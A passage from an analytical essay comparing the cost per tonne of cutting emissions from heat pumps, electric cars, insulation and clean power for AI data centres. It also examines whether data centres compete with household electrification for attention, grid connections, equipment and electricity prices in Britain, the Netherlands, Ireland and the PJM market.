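Texas has no such cap, so an extra MWh there adds its full emissions. Europe could also loosen its cap. *EU loosens carbon market rules to let industry pollute for longer* (Makuch, 2026) reports that a law proposed in July 2026 would let power stations and heavy industry keep emitting well into the 2040s. Data centres make the cap more expensive to keep, and if governments respond by issuing more allowances, data centres will have raised Europe's emissions.

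## What a tonne of avoided emissions costs in each sector, and how long it takes

Heat pumps and clean power for data centres can both cut emissions. Anyone with a limited budget needs to know how much each costs per tonne of CO2 avoided (its abatement cost) and how many years the cut takes.

### Why the last tonne should cost the same everywhere

Economists usually advise spreading effort so that the last tonne avoided costs the same in every sector. Suppose avoiding the last tonne costs $150 in one sector and $50 in another. Avoiding one tonne less in the first and one more in the second saves $100 without changing total emissions. Such swaps keep saving money until the two costs are equal.

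An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A country wants to cut its combined emissions from heating and data centres by 60 Mt a year. People make the cheapest changes first, so each further tonne costs more. The cost of the next tonne starts at zero in both sectors and rises with every million tonnes cut, by $2 in heating and by $10 in data centres. The total cost of cutting *h* Mt from heating is therefore *h*² million dollars, and the total cost of cutting *d* Mt from data centres is 5*d*² million dollars.

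The last tonne costs the same in both sectors when 2*h* = 10*d*. Since *h* + *d* = 60, heating cuts 50 Mt, data centres cut 10 Mt, and the last tonne costs $100 in each.

| Plan | Heating | Data centres | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only heating | 60 Mt | 0 | $3.6 billion |
| Same cost for the last tonne | 50 Mt | 10 Mt | $3.0 billion |
| Same number of tonnes | 30 Mt | 30 Mt | $5.4 billion |

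To check that no other split is cheaper, move *t* Mt from data centres to heating:

(50 + *t*)² + 5(10 − *t*)² = 3,000 + 6*t*²

Every other split costs more than $3.0 billion, because *t*² is positive unless *t* is zero. In the cheapest split, the sector with more low-cost cuts makes most of the reductions, but leaving the other sector out would add $600 million to the cost.

### What a carbon price does to the ranking

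Suppose the government charges $100 for every tonne of emissions from heating and data centres. Building owners and data centre companies will make any change that costs less than $100 a tonne, and pay the charge when a change would cost more. In this example, heating emissions fall by 50 Mt and data centre emissions by 10 Mt. No official has to compare the two sectors, know what a heat pump costs, or decide whether boilers or AI should come first.

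If the $100 carbon price applies only to data centres, they still cut emissions by 10 Mt, but heating emissions don't fall, even though the next tonne would cost almost nothing to avoid. Officials should then turn to heating because it has no carbon price, however large or small the sector is. The EU is in roughly this position until 2028, since its carbon market covers power stations but not yet household boilers. Texas has no carbon price on either a data centre's gas plant or a family's furnace, so people there have to compare the costs of cutting emissions from each directly.

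Energy taxes can also distort the choice. In *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), Britain's official climate adviser, the Climate Change Committee, recommends making electricity cheaper so that more people switch to electric equipment.

### Costs per tonne

The committee calculates abatement cost by comparing a low-carbon machine with the one it replaces over its whole life:

abatement cost = extra lifetime cost ÷ tonnes avoided over the lifetime

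It discounts both costs and tonnes at 3.5% a year and leaves out taxes and subsidies. A negative result means the low-carbon choice saves money. The table gives the committee's figures for electric cars. The other rows are rough estimates that apply the same method to the equipment in earlier examples, at $1.25 to the pound.

| Measure | Cost per tonne of CO2 | Cut per year | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
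| Electric car or van (Britain) | $275 in 2025, −$260 in 2050 | 3.1 to 3.9 tonnes for a typical American car | About 15 years to replace most of a fleet |
| Heat pump replacing a gas boiler (Britain) | $430 to $1,200 now, about $250 at 2050 prices | 0.7 to 2.0 tonnes per home | 15 years or more |
| Air conditioner that also heats (United States) | $10 to $60 | 0.7 to 2.0 tonnes per home | When the old unit wears out |
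| Insulation | About zero for a loft, $1,000 for solid walls | 0.2 to 0.5 tonnes per home | Days per home, decades for a country |
| Efficient air conditioner (India) | −$140 to $40 | 0.3 tonnes per unit | At once for new buyers, 12 years for the rest |
| Data centre power, matched yearly | $28 or more, with no upper limit | 0 to 350,000 tonnes per 100 MW | A few years |
| Data centre power, matched hourly | $28 to $94 | 230,000 to 790,000 tonnes per 100 MW | A few years, longer for the last hours |

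**Electric cars.** Each year's figure is an average over all the electric cars on the road that year, so the 2025 figure includes expensive ones bought earlier. The committee expects new electric cars to match the price of petrol cars between 2026 and 2028. After that a buyer saves on both the car and the fuel, and the cost per tonne falls below zero well before 2050.

**Heat pumps.** The committee estimates that an average British heat pump costs £10,900 in 2025, excluding any new hot water tank or bigger radiators. If a boiler costs £3,000 and both machines last 15 years, the extra £7,900 comes to about £690 a year. The example household would avoid 1.98 tonnes a year at £350 a tonne on a very clean grid, or 0.72 tonnes at £950 a tonne on a gas-fired grid.

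These calculations assume equal running costs. A heat pump uses 3,600 kWh of electricity in place of 12,000 kWh of gas, so it is cheaper to run only if a kWh of electricity costs less than 3.3 times as much as a kWh of gas. On the clean grid, an extra £100 a year on the energy bill adds £50 to the cost of each tonne avoided.

American homes with central air conditioning have a much cheaper option. Upgrading to a model that can also heat typically adds $200 to $500, according to *Heat Pumps Step Up*, Heat Pumping Technologies' summary of the IEA's *Heat Pump Monitor 2026*. If the new unit takes over all the heating, each tonne of avoided emissions costs $10 to $60. Prices vary by as much as 60% between comparable products in the same region.

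**Insulation.** Loft insulation would just about pay for itself if it cost £1,000, lasted 40 years and saved a tenth of the household's gas, at 4p per kWh. If solid wall insulation cost £12,000 and saved a quarter of the gas, avoiding a tonne of CO2 would cost about £820. Nesta, a British research charity, notes that the committee's plan seems to insulate few solid walls and gets only 7% of homes' carbon savings from efficiency measures. Insulation avoids far less CO2 once a house has a heat pump running on clean electricity, so the cost per tonne of each measure depends on which is installed first.

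**Air conditioners.** Suppose an efficient unit in India costs $300 more, lasts 12 years and uses 1 MWh a year instead of 1.5 MWh. At 10 cents per kWh, it saves $50 a year on electricity. Spread over 12 years at a 3.5% discount rate, the extra $300 costs $31 a year, so the buyer saves $19 a year overall. A family that has to borrow at 20% pays $68 a year and loses $18. The range in the table covers price differences of $100 to $600 at the 3.5% rate.

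Negative costs are also a poor guide to which measure to put first. If two machines each save their owner $40 a year, but one avoids 0.2 tonnes of CO2 a year and the other 0.4, their abatement costs are −$200 and −$100 a tonne. The first looks better, although the second saves the same amount of money and avoids twice as much CO2.

### What clean power costs a data centre

*How much can we save?* (2025) divides the price of a clean-power certificate by the grid's emissions per MWh to get a cost per tonne avoided. At the study's assumed prices of $1 to $20 per MWh and grid emissions of 0.4 tonnes per MWh, certificates cost $2.50 to $50 a tonne. But the study warns that voluntary certificates vary in quality, and one from a wind farm that would have run anyway avoids no emissions.

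EPRI's premiums of $11 per MWh for yearly matching and $25 for hourly matching are a better starting point, because they come from a model in which companies build new plants. These premiums equal $28 and $63 per tonne of avoided emissions if the clean power replaces gas, while hourly matching costs $28 a tonne if the power replaces coal.

Yearly matching can be worse value than it appears. In the earlier example of a grid with surplus midday solar power, a 100 MW data centre using yearly matching still added 640 tonnes of emissions a day. Hourly matching would avoid those emissions for $60,000 a day, or $94 a tonne.

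NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* supports EPRI's estimate of a $14 per MWh gap between the two methods. It reports that hourly matching at hydrogen plants added $0.68 to $1.18 per kilogram of hydrogen, depending on the year's weather. At about 50 kWh of electricity per kilogram, that is $14 to $24 per MWh. Protecting against bad weather years raised the figure to about $26 per MWh.

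Companies can lower the premium by moving some work to other hours or places. *Spatio-temporal load shifting for truly clean computing* (2024) found that each extra percentage point of movable load cut the cost of hourly matching by about €1.29 per MWh. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, modelled European data centres that could adjust about 20% of their load, and found savings of up to €1.7 billion and 5 Mt of CO2 a year by 2035.

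Moving work is cheap only when a company has spare chips. *Coordinating GPU Data Centers and Power Grid Regulation Service* (2026) assumes servers that cost $235,000 each and draw 7 kW. If they last five years, leaving them idle long enough to save one MWh wastes about $770 of equipment time. On a gas-fired grid, that is over $1,900 per tonne of emissions avoided.

Hourly matching costs little compared with the data centre itself. The same study estimates that the building for a 100 MW data centre costs $800 million, spread over 15 years. About 13,000 servers would cost another $3.1 billion, and power at 7 cents per kWh would cost $61 million a year. The total is roughly $730 million a year before interest, and hourly matching would add $22 million, or 3%.

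Even the most ambitious companies still fall short of this standard. Google reported a score of 66% for hourly clean power in 2024, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). It expects its German sites to reach 85% in 2026 under a contract that combines wind, solar and storage (Global Renewables Alliance, *Google and ENGIE Advance New Model for High-impact Corporate Sourcing*). But Rystad Energy's *European data center PPAs fall even as capacity buildout accelerates* says Google now considers its hourly target difficult to reach, and Microsoft is reportedly reconsidering its own. The obstacle is probably speed more than price. Wood Mackenzie's *Decarbonising data centres* (2026) finds that companies rushing to expand prioritise securing any power over securing clean power.

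### What the IEA counts as cost-effective

The IEA's *Special Report on Electrification*, published in September 2026, provides the strongest cost evidence for starting with transport and heating. It found that existing technology could cost-effectively raise electricity's share of the world's final energy from 23% to about 33%. According to the climate media platform We Don't Have Time, electric vehicles could already compete for about half of the road transport that now runs on oil, and for more than 80% if batteries keep getting cheaper. Electric heating could compete for about half of the world's space heating.

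Half of road transport's emissions is 3,000 Mt a year. Charging the new vehicles at today's average of 430 grams per kWh would add back between a third and a half of that, depending on which cars they replace. The net cut would be 1,500 to 2,000 Mt a year, at least 25 times what eliminating all emissions from AI-focused data centres would save. The vehicles would cost no more over their lifetimes than the ones they replaced.

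The IEA based the 33% on 2025 prices, before the conflict in the Middle East made oil and gas more expensive. Farand (2026) reports in *Electricity could meet a third of global consumption by 2035* that those higher prices could make even more electrification worthwhile. Das reports in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* that 25 countries have announced new electrification policies since February 2026.

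Much of what pays for itself is already happening. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) forecasts that electric cars will make up 27% of the world's car sales this year. The rest is slower because new machines cost more upfront, even when they save money later, and people rarely replace a working boiler. Britain's figures also show that heat pumps are still expensive for the other half of space heating.

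A measure with a negative cost to society can still be expensive to subsidise, because some of the money may go to people who would have acted without it. If a government gives £2,000 each to 100 people who buy electric cars, and 80 of them would have bought one anyway, it has paid £10,000 for each additional electric car.

### When the dearer measure should start first

The equal-cost rule seems to imply that countries should finish the cheap measures before starting on the dear ones. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2014), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, showed that this can be a costly mistake when the dear measures take a long time. Their model has two measures with invented values:

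| | "Cheap" | "Deep" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne | $30 | $60 |
| Largest possible cut | 1,500 Mt a year | 3,500 Mt a year |
| Fastest growth | 60 Mt more each year | 50 Mt more each year |
| Time to reach the full cut | 25 years | 70 years |

The speed limits stand for shortages of skilled workers and factories, and for equipment that people won't scrap early. The model's economy emits 5,000 Mt a year from 2000 and has to cut that by 75%, or 3,750 Mt, by 2050. One can find the start dates by working backwards:

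1. The cheap measure can supply at most 1,500 Mt. At 60 Mt a year this takes 25 years, so it has to start in about 2026.
2. The deep measure has to supply the other 2,250 Mt. At 50 Mt a year this takes 45 years, so it has to start in about 2006.

The deep measure therefore starts 20 years before the cheaper one, even though it costs more. If the country waits until 2021 to begin the deep measure, that measure can avoid only 1,500 Mt by 2050. The two measures together then avoid 3,000 Mt, and the country misses its target however much it is willing to pay.

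The result is weaker when the goal is to limit total emissions over the period, which reflects the climate problem better because CO2 accumulates. With a limit of 175,000 Mt, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte found that the cheap measure should start first, but that the deep measure should start in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full potential. The safer lesson is to start the slow measures early, alongside the quick ones.

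A carbon price alone may not achieve this. Installers will train and manufacturers will expand their factories only if they expect the price to be high in future, and governments find it hard to promise that credibly. A price high enough to start the deep measure immediately would also start the cheap one too soon. The authors therefore see a role for targets in particular sectors, such as efficiency standards for cars.

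### Boilers, cars and gas plants

If boilers last 15 years and Britain wants none by 2050, households have to stop buying them by 2035. Installers would then need to fit about 1.5 million heat pumps a year, up from 60,000 in 2023, according to figures in PBC Today. An industry growing by 30% a year would take just over 12 years to achieve that 25-fold increase, which leaves no slack before the 2035 deadline. A five-year pause would mean either keeping boilers until 2055 or scrapping ones that still work.

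Sales can grow that fast, at least for a while. The BBC's *More people buying electric cars and heat pumps than ever before* reports that British heat pump sales rose by more than half in one year but remained well below target. Paying $430 or more a tonne for heat pumps today may therefore be sensible even while cheaper emissions cuts remain elsewhere, as long as the money pays to train installers and brings prices down. This reasoning does not justify a subsidy that only raises the prices existing installers charge.

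Cars are also replaced slowly. New Energy World reports that under the committee's plan, nearly all new British cars and vans will be electric by 2030, but electric ones will make up only a little over three quarters of those on the road in 2040. The argument about slow sectors matters less for cars than for boilers, because electric cars are becoming the cheaper choice anyway.

The reason to act early on AI is instead that once a company builds a gas plant, it locks in future emissions. Comparing the emissions locked in by each year's purchases shows how much is at stake.

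If the number of machines in use stays constant, those bought in one year will emit as much over their lives as all the machines in use emit in a year. The heating equipment bought in one year will therefore emit up to 4,000 Mt over its life, and the road vehicles up to 6,000 Mt, less the share that is already electric. The on-site gas plants that the IEA expects data centres to have by 2030 would emit 1,100 to 2,000 Mt over 30 years, or roughly 250 to 450 Mt for each year of construction.

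On this measure, a year's delay in heating matters about ten times as much as a year's delay in AI. The estimate for AI leaves out new power plants that serve data centres through the grid, but it would take very many of them to close the gap. Slow turnover is therefore a reason to prioritise buildings, although cutting emissions from AI requires far fewer people to change their minds.

### Millions of households or a few companies

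Households would deliver about a third of Britain's emissions cuts in 2040, with 72% of that share coming from buying electric cars and heat pumps, according to *Seventh Carbon Budget advice* (Natzler, 2025). The average household would save £1,080 a year by 2050, but Leather (2025) notes in *The grass is greener on the net zero side* that families face upfront costs first.

Switching a 100 MW data centre from gas to hourly matched clean power avoids as much CO2 as installing heat pumps in about 177,000 British homes, even on a very clean grid. The heat pumps would cost the homeowners £1.4 billion in total, while the switch would cost one company $22 million a year.

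However, such easy cuts are limited. Hourly matching for all 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres would cost about $3.9 billion a year at EPRI's premium and avoid around 60 Mt on average emission factors. That is cheap for the industry and worth doing at a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne, but more than 99% of the world's emissions from burning fuel would remain. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electrification already addresses about 60% of global emissions, mainly from power generation and road transport, at little or no extra cost.

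### How the answer depends on who is deciding

A government can act on both by spending money and making rules. The Climate Change Committee estimates that public support for home heating could average £6 billion a year from 2025 to 2035, or closer to £1 billion if the government quickly sets an end date for gas boilers and adopts other policies to build the market. Requiring data centres to pay for new clean power costs the treasury little. If a government can't set a uniform carbon price, it should spend its own money on slow measures that households can't afford and use rules where companies can pay.

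The best estimates of these costs are still rough. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) varied the prices of heat pumps, electric cars and fuel, among other assumptions, and found that the net cost of Britain's whole plan for cutting emissions ranged from zero to 0.5% of GDP a year. Governments most need to know how many extra heat pumps are installed for each pound of subsidy, and what installation costs in different kinds of homes.

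**A campaign group** pays for persuasion while others pay for the equipment, so its cost per tonne depends on its chance of success. Suppose it has $500,000 to spend on one campaign. Bringing forward Britain's end date for boilers by one year would avoid about 45 Mt, which works out at $1.10 a tonne if the chance of success is 1%. Moving one 100 MW data centre from gas to clean power for 30 years would avoid 10.5 Mt, or $4.80 a tonne at the same odds. But if the data centre campaign has a 10% chance, its cost falls to 48 cents a tonne, making it cheaper than the boiler campaign. To estimate these odds, the group needs a record of which past campaigns changed a decision, which hardly anybody keeps.

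An AI company has little influence over boilers but chooses its own power supply. Hourly matching costs $28 to $94 a tonne, well below the $280 that *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) uses as the price of removing a tonne of CO2 from the air. Before a company orders turbines, it should get a price for clean power at the same site and at others, including the cost of waiting. Outsiders can't check that choice, because companies rarely publish what a year's delay would cost them.

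**An individual** has the most influence when a boiler, car or air conditioner wears out, because a replacement has to be bought anyway and a cleaner one adds only the difference in price. Someone who scraps a five-year-old boiler also throws away ten years of use. An American replacing a central air conditioner should ask for one that also heats. A British homeowner should get heat pump quotes before the boiler fails, because a family without heating in January will usually take whatever an installer can fit that week. National averages help little, because the homeowner needs to know how efficiently a heat pump would run with the house's own radiators, which often takes a survey.

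## Whether AI competes with heating and transport for attention, power and money

A homeowner can replace a boiler and also sign a petition against a data centre's gas plant. Ranking one above the other matters only if doing one makes the other less likely. Masley assumes it does when he says that people's time, money and attention are limited. Competition for attention needs to be tested separately from competition for power, because a person may be able to take up a new cause without dropping an old one, while a full substation can't supply another customer.

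### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists call one form of this assumption the "finite pool of worry". People have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat alarms them more, others alarm them less. The idea gained support after the 2008 financial crash, when studies found people more likely to doubt climate change, according to Anthropocene's *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic?* (2021).

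COVID-19 provided a better test, because it gave most of the world a large new worry within weeks. The British study described in Anthropocene surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. It found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China by surveying people about both and tracking the news and Twitter. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

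Some research on social media supports the original idea of a finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter and American wildfires had burned more land. But tweet counts measure what people discuss, and people can stay worried about a subject without posting about it, so the result fits a finite pool of attention at least as well. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, an analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, also notes that surveys favour the attention theory.

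Masley complains that warnings about chatbots crowd out better advice, and the pandemic studies make this competition for attention plausible. But they don't show that it happens, because AI's energy use, unlike a virus, is itself a climate topic. A news story about a data centre's gas turbines may replace one about heat pumps or one unrelated to climate.

Much of the attention to data centres also comes from people with concerns other than emissions. The IEA reports that surveys increasingly find people worried about AI's effects on jobs and the economy as well as the environment, and that data centres have become a focus of anger about energy prices. A resident who opposes a data centre over electricity bills would probably not otherwise have campaigned for heat pumps.

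### Small measures and support for a carbon tax

A small measure could also do harm by making a larger one seem unnecessary. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments published in 2019. In most of them, Americans recruited online imagined they were policymakers. The large measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the small one was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out.

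In the simplest experiment, half the participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though they could have chosen both.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support when the small measure was also on offer, or came first |
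|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green electricity nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Changed order of questions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Changed order, second test | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The two repeats and the last test gave weaker results that could have been due to chance. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider small to moderate. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the carbon tax. They weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, because the retirement nudge had no effect on support for the tax.

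The last experiment also tested whether telling people that the nudge would do little about total emissions would restore support for the tax. It rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge stayed at around 80%. A campaign for clean power at data centres could do the same by stating AI's share of world emissions, which is well under 1%.

The choices were hypothetical, so the participants gave up nothing. The small measure was also a policy for household electricity, so the results apply only loosely to a law that requires technology companies to buy clean power. They are more relevant to advice about chatbots, since giving up a chatbot is also easy and has little effect on emissions.

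### From one green act to the next

Other researchers have studied how doing one thing for the environment affects people's later behaviour. Psychologists call this effect "spillover". It is positive if someone who starts recycling then drives less, and negative if that person feels entitled to an extra flight.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies that had each changed one green behaviour and then measured at least one other. The average spillover was 0.17 standard deviations for people's intentions, −0.03 for what they did and −0.01 for their support for policies. If intentions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.17 means that about 57% of the people who took the first step had stronger intentions than the typical person who didn't. The same calculation for what people did gives about 49%, barely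 different from the 50% expected if there were no effect.

*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated the analysis with 38 studies of 26,613 people and found an average spillover effect on behaviour of 0.01, with a 95% probability that the true value lay between −0.13 and 0.16. Spillover was most likely to be positive when a campaign left people free to choose and explained its reasons. Maki and colleagues had also found better results when campaigns avoided guilt, which is a reason not to shame people for using chatbots.

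Differences between the studies may explain why Maki and colleagues found a near-zero effect on policy support while the carbon tax experiments found a fall in support for the tax. Maki and colleagues looked at people who had already done something green, while the carbon tax experiments presented two policies together. Signing a petition for a data centre law is more like the carbon tax experiments. Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025), who are running a project with 55 studies, say that evidence on support for climate policy is still scarce.

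The experiments by Hagmann, Maki and Geiger's groups all predate ChatGPT, so none tested a campaign about data centres. To test one directly, researchers could show it to a random half of a large group, show the rest something unrelated, and record who looked into a heat pump or joined a climate organisation over the following year.

### How much displacement would matter

Even a very small loss of attention could cancel the benefit of a campaign aimed at ordinary chatbot users:

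1. By Masley's fuller estimate, ten prompts a day cause about 1 kg of CO2 a year. Persuading 1,000 people to stop therefore saves about 1 tonne.
2. Replacing one gas boiler with a heat pump saves between 0.7 and 2.0 tonnes a year.
3. If the campaign leads one or two of those 1,000 people to put off a heat pump for a year, it probably saves nothing.

Psychologists could hardly detect an effect that small. If 5% of people would have bought a heat pump and the campaign lowered this to 4.9%, an experiment would need roughly 740,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. That is far more people than in all the studies in Geiger's review combined. Spillover research therefore can't show that advice about chatbots is harmless.

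A campaign that persuades a company to move a 100 MW data centre from gas to clean power can save as much CO2 as 177,000 heat pumps. To cancel that benefit, the campaign would have to make at least that many households put off buying a heat pump. Distraction is therefore a weak objection to demanding clean power from the companies that run chatbots, though it remains a serious one to telling people to use chatbots less.

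### Britain's queue for connections

Competition for physical resources is easier to trace. A data centre needs a grid connection, transformers and power stations. If these are scarce, other customers may have to wait longer or pay more, and some will keep their boilers and petrol cars.

Large new users of electricity in Britain join a queue for a grid connection. Contracts in the queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem. About 315 data centre projects account for roughly 73 GW, more than Britain's peak demand of 45 GW. The often-quoted figures of 140 data centres and 50 GW come from an earlier survey by the grid operator. In that survey, 71 data centres needing around 20 GW had a financial commitment and a final decision to invest, according to *The new race for power*, a guide to the reforms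 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Developers will probably never build much of the 73 GW. At the regulator's average of £9.5 million per MW, building all of it would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the country's annual GDP. Holding a place in the queue has been cheap, while land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. A developer can therefore hold several places and profit by selling one. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers changed at least 9 GW of connection requests from batteries to data centres.

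Projects that exist only on paper still cause delays, because network companies have to plan for them and keep capacity free. Charging hubs and factories switching from gas to electricity can wait in the same queue. After data centres, the main applicants are hydrogen plants, industry and transport. The queue affects home heat pumps less directly, because they usually connect to local wires. Data centres larger than 100 MW account for 93% of the capacity the sector has requested, so most of the pressure is on the high-voltage grid.

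But that grid also supplies the local wires, and data centres could use a lot of its capacity. If the 20 GW of data centres with firm investment plans ran at full power on a cold evening, they would draw the same power as ten million heat pumps at 2 kW each. Actual demand would be lower at first, because companies fill data centres gradually and often request larger connections than they initially need.

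Ofgem proposes a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centres above 40 MW. For a 100 MW project, that is £24 million to £71 million, which the developer gets back once the site is connected. Ofgem says its wider connection reforms have already brought 7.8 GW of projects forward by an average of six years, and it expects the new measures to have a similar effect on demand projects. The deposit could help transport without blocking any data centre that a company seriously intends to build.

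The government also wants to reserve scarce grid capacity for projects it considers strategic. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* gives examples including car-charging hubs, factory electrification and AI Growth Zones, which are areas the government has selected for data centres. If a data centre in one of these zones and a charging hub both need the last capacity at a substation, officials will have to decide which is more urgent, and they could choose the data centre.

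### Dutch households join the waiting list

In the Netherlands, grid shortages already affect people who want to give up gas or petrol. More than 14,000 large customers were waiting for a connection in late 2025, almost 20% more than a year earlier, according to *Queue on the power grid could slow down the mobility transition* (2025), a summary of work by the Dutch research institute TNO.

Grid operators used to reserve capacity for homes and small businesses. According to RVO's *Priority during power grid shortage*, small customers without priority have also had to join the waiting list since 1 July 2026. Priority goes to customers who relieve the grid, to emergency services and defence, and to basic needs such as housing and schools. Households that want to upgrade an existing connection may have to wait. The Municipality of Wassenaar's *Waiting list for all requests for power connections*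 says residents will no longer get automatic approval for faster car charging or for taking a home off gas.

The Dutch government went further in Utrecht, where in April 2026 it paused all requests for new or heavier grid connections in and around the city, though 35,000 planned homes kept their places. Some types of heat pump need the heavier connections, according to DutchNews.nl's *No new electricity connections in Utrecht due to grid capacity* (2026). Many smaller heat pumps don't, so the pause delays installation for only some households.

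TNO concludes that waiting lists would delay public chargers and so slow the adoption of electric cars. Drivers with a private driveway or a large enough connection could still charge at home, but small firms with company cars and people in flats would find it harder to switch. The study explores likely effects and doesn't measure how many people kept a petrol car, but it is the most direct evidence here linking grid shortages to the uptake of clean technology.

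Data centres are probably not the main cause of the Dutch shortage of grid capacity. They used 5.1 TWh in 2024, or 4.6% of the country's electricity, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. KVK's *How to deal with grid congestion*, a guide for businesses, lists heat pumps and car chargers among the causes, so electrifying heating and transport can make further electrification harder. However, most Dutch data centres are around Amsterdam, where they use much more than 4.6% of the available capacity.

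The delays are expensive whoever causes them. *Spotlight on*, an article about congestion from the annual report of the grid operator Alliander, cites an estimate that congestion costs Dutch society €10 billion to €40 billion a year. It also says that people can suddenly find they cannot get the upgrade they need for a charging station.

### Ireland limited data centres first

Data centres put far more pressure on Ireland's grid. They used about 7.6 TWh in 2025, or 23% of metered electricity, compared with 28% for all homes, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). Stand-alone car chargers used only 0.047 TWh, though the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026) reports that this was 42% more than in 2024. The charger figure excludes most home charging, so it is a poor guide to the number of electric cars.

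Ireland responded with an effective moratorium on new data centre connections from 2021 until late 2025, and developers had to generate their own power or build outside the Dublin area, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23 percent of Ireland's electricity supply in 2025*. Data centres' electricity consumption kept rising despite these restrictions.

New rules in December 2025 reopened Ireland's grid to data centres on stricter terms. Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* reports that they must match at least 80% of their annual demand with new renewable projects. Large ones must also provide flexible generation for all of their demand. The policy could attract another 5.8 GW of data centres, almost as much as the country's record winter peak demand, according to a market survey described in The Irish Times' *New data centres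 may need additional electricity supply* (2025).

The 80% requirement would make a 100 MW data centre support about 0.7 TWh of new renewable generation a year. But because the matching is annual, the site could still rely on gas on a windless January evening, when heat pumps need the most power.

Whether a household can have a charger depends on local grid capacity and the order in which the operator connects people, so the amount of electricity AI uses doesn't determine it. Dutch households are waiting even though data centres use less than 5% of the country's electricity, while Ireland made data centres wait when they were using several times that share.

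### Turbines, transformers and batteries

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA reports that supply chains for other electrical equipment are also tight. Heat pumps and electric cars need enough power stations to meet demand on winter evenings. If data centre companies buy up the turbines, a utility may keep an old plant running for longer or pay more for a new one. Depending on prices, it might also build batteries and wind farms sooner, so the turbine shortage could either raise or lower emissions.

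Competition for transformers is more direct, since wind farms, charging hubs, factories and data centres all need them. Electricians can also choose between these projects, although one who wires data centres isn't necessarily qualified to fit heat pumps.

Batteries are much less of a problem. The agency expects that companies could install 20 to 25 GW of them at data centres by 2030. If each could run at full power for four hours, they would store 80 to 100 GWh, about as much as 1.5 million electric cars with 60 kWh batteries. Carmakers sell more than ten times that many electric cars every year. AI data centres may help carmakers a little, because the newest ones use high-voltage electronics developed for electric vehicles and renewable energy, and larger orders can lower costs.

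### What AI adds to a heat pump's running costs

Electricity prices affect every household on a grid. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, the American grid that serves northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year, and customers cover the cost through their bills.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
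| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

These prices come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which notes that a price cap kept the last three from going higher. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, or 38%. He put their share of the combined cost of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%.

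A rough calculation shows what this means for a household that is thinking about a heat pump. Suppose it uses 10,000 kWh a year and 3 kW at the hours of highest demand:

1. At $325 per MW per day, 3 kW of capacity costs 3 × $0.325 × 365 = $356 a year.
2. Data centres' 38% share of that is $135.
3. Spread over 10,000 kWh, the $135 adds 1.35 cents to each kWh.
4. A heat pump that uses 3,600 kWh therefore costs $49 more a year to run, and an electric car that uses 3,450 kWh costs $47 more.

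This is a high estimate, because data centres pay for some of the extra capacity themselves. But $49 is 8% of what the example household would spend on gas at 5 cents per kWh, and it adds between $25 and $70 to the cost of each tonne of emissions the heat pump avoids. That could dissuade a family that would barely save money by switching. It is much less likely to deter anyone from buying an electric car, because the petrol the car replaces would cost around $1,800 a year at $3.50 a gallon.

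Large charging stations face a bigger increase. An energy company executive estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to a second Utility Dive report on the auction. A lorry depot with the same demand could avoid much of that cost by charging outside peak hours.

### Who is to blame for the higher prices

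High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, so customers are paying much more for mostly the same plants. Power Magazine reported that the July auction secured only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity. PJM (2026) said the total capacity secured was 6,831 MW less than it needs for reliable supply. New Jersey's investigation found that uncertainty about data centre growth and PJM's own reforms was discouraging investors.

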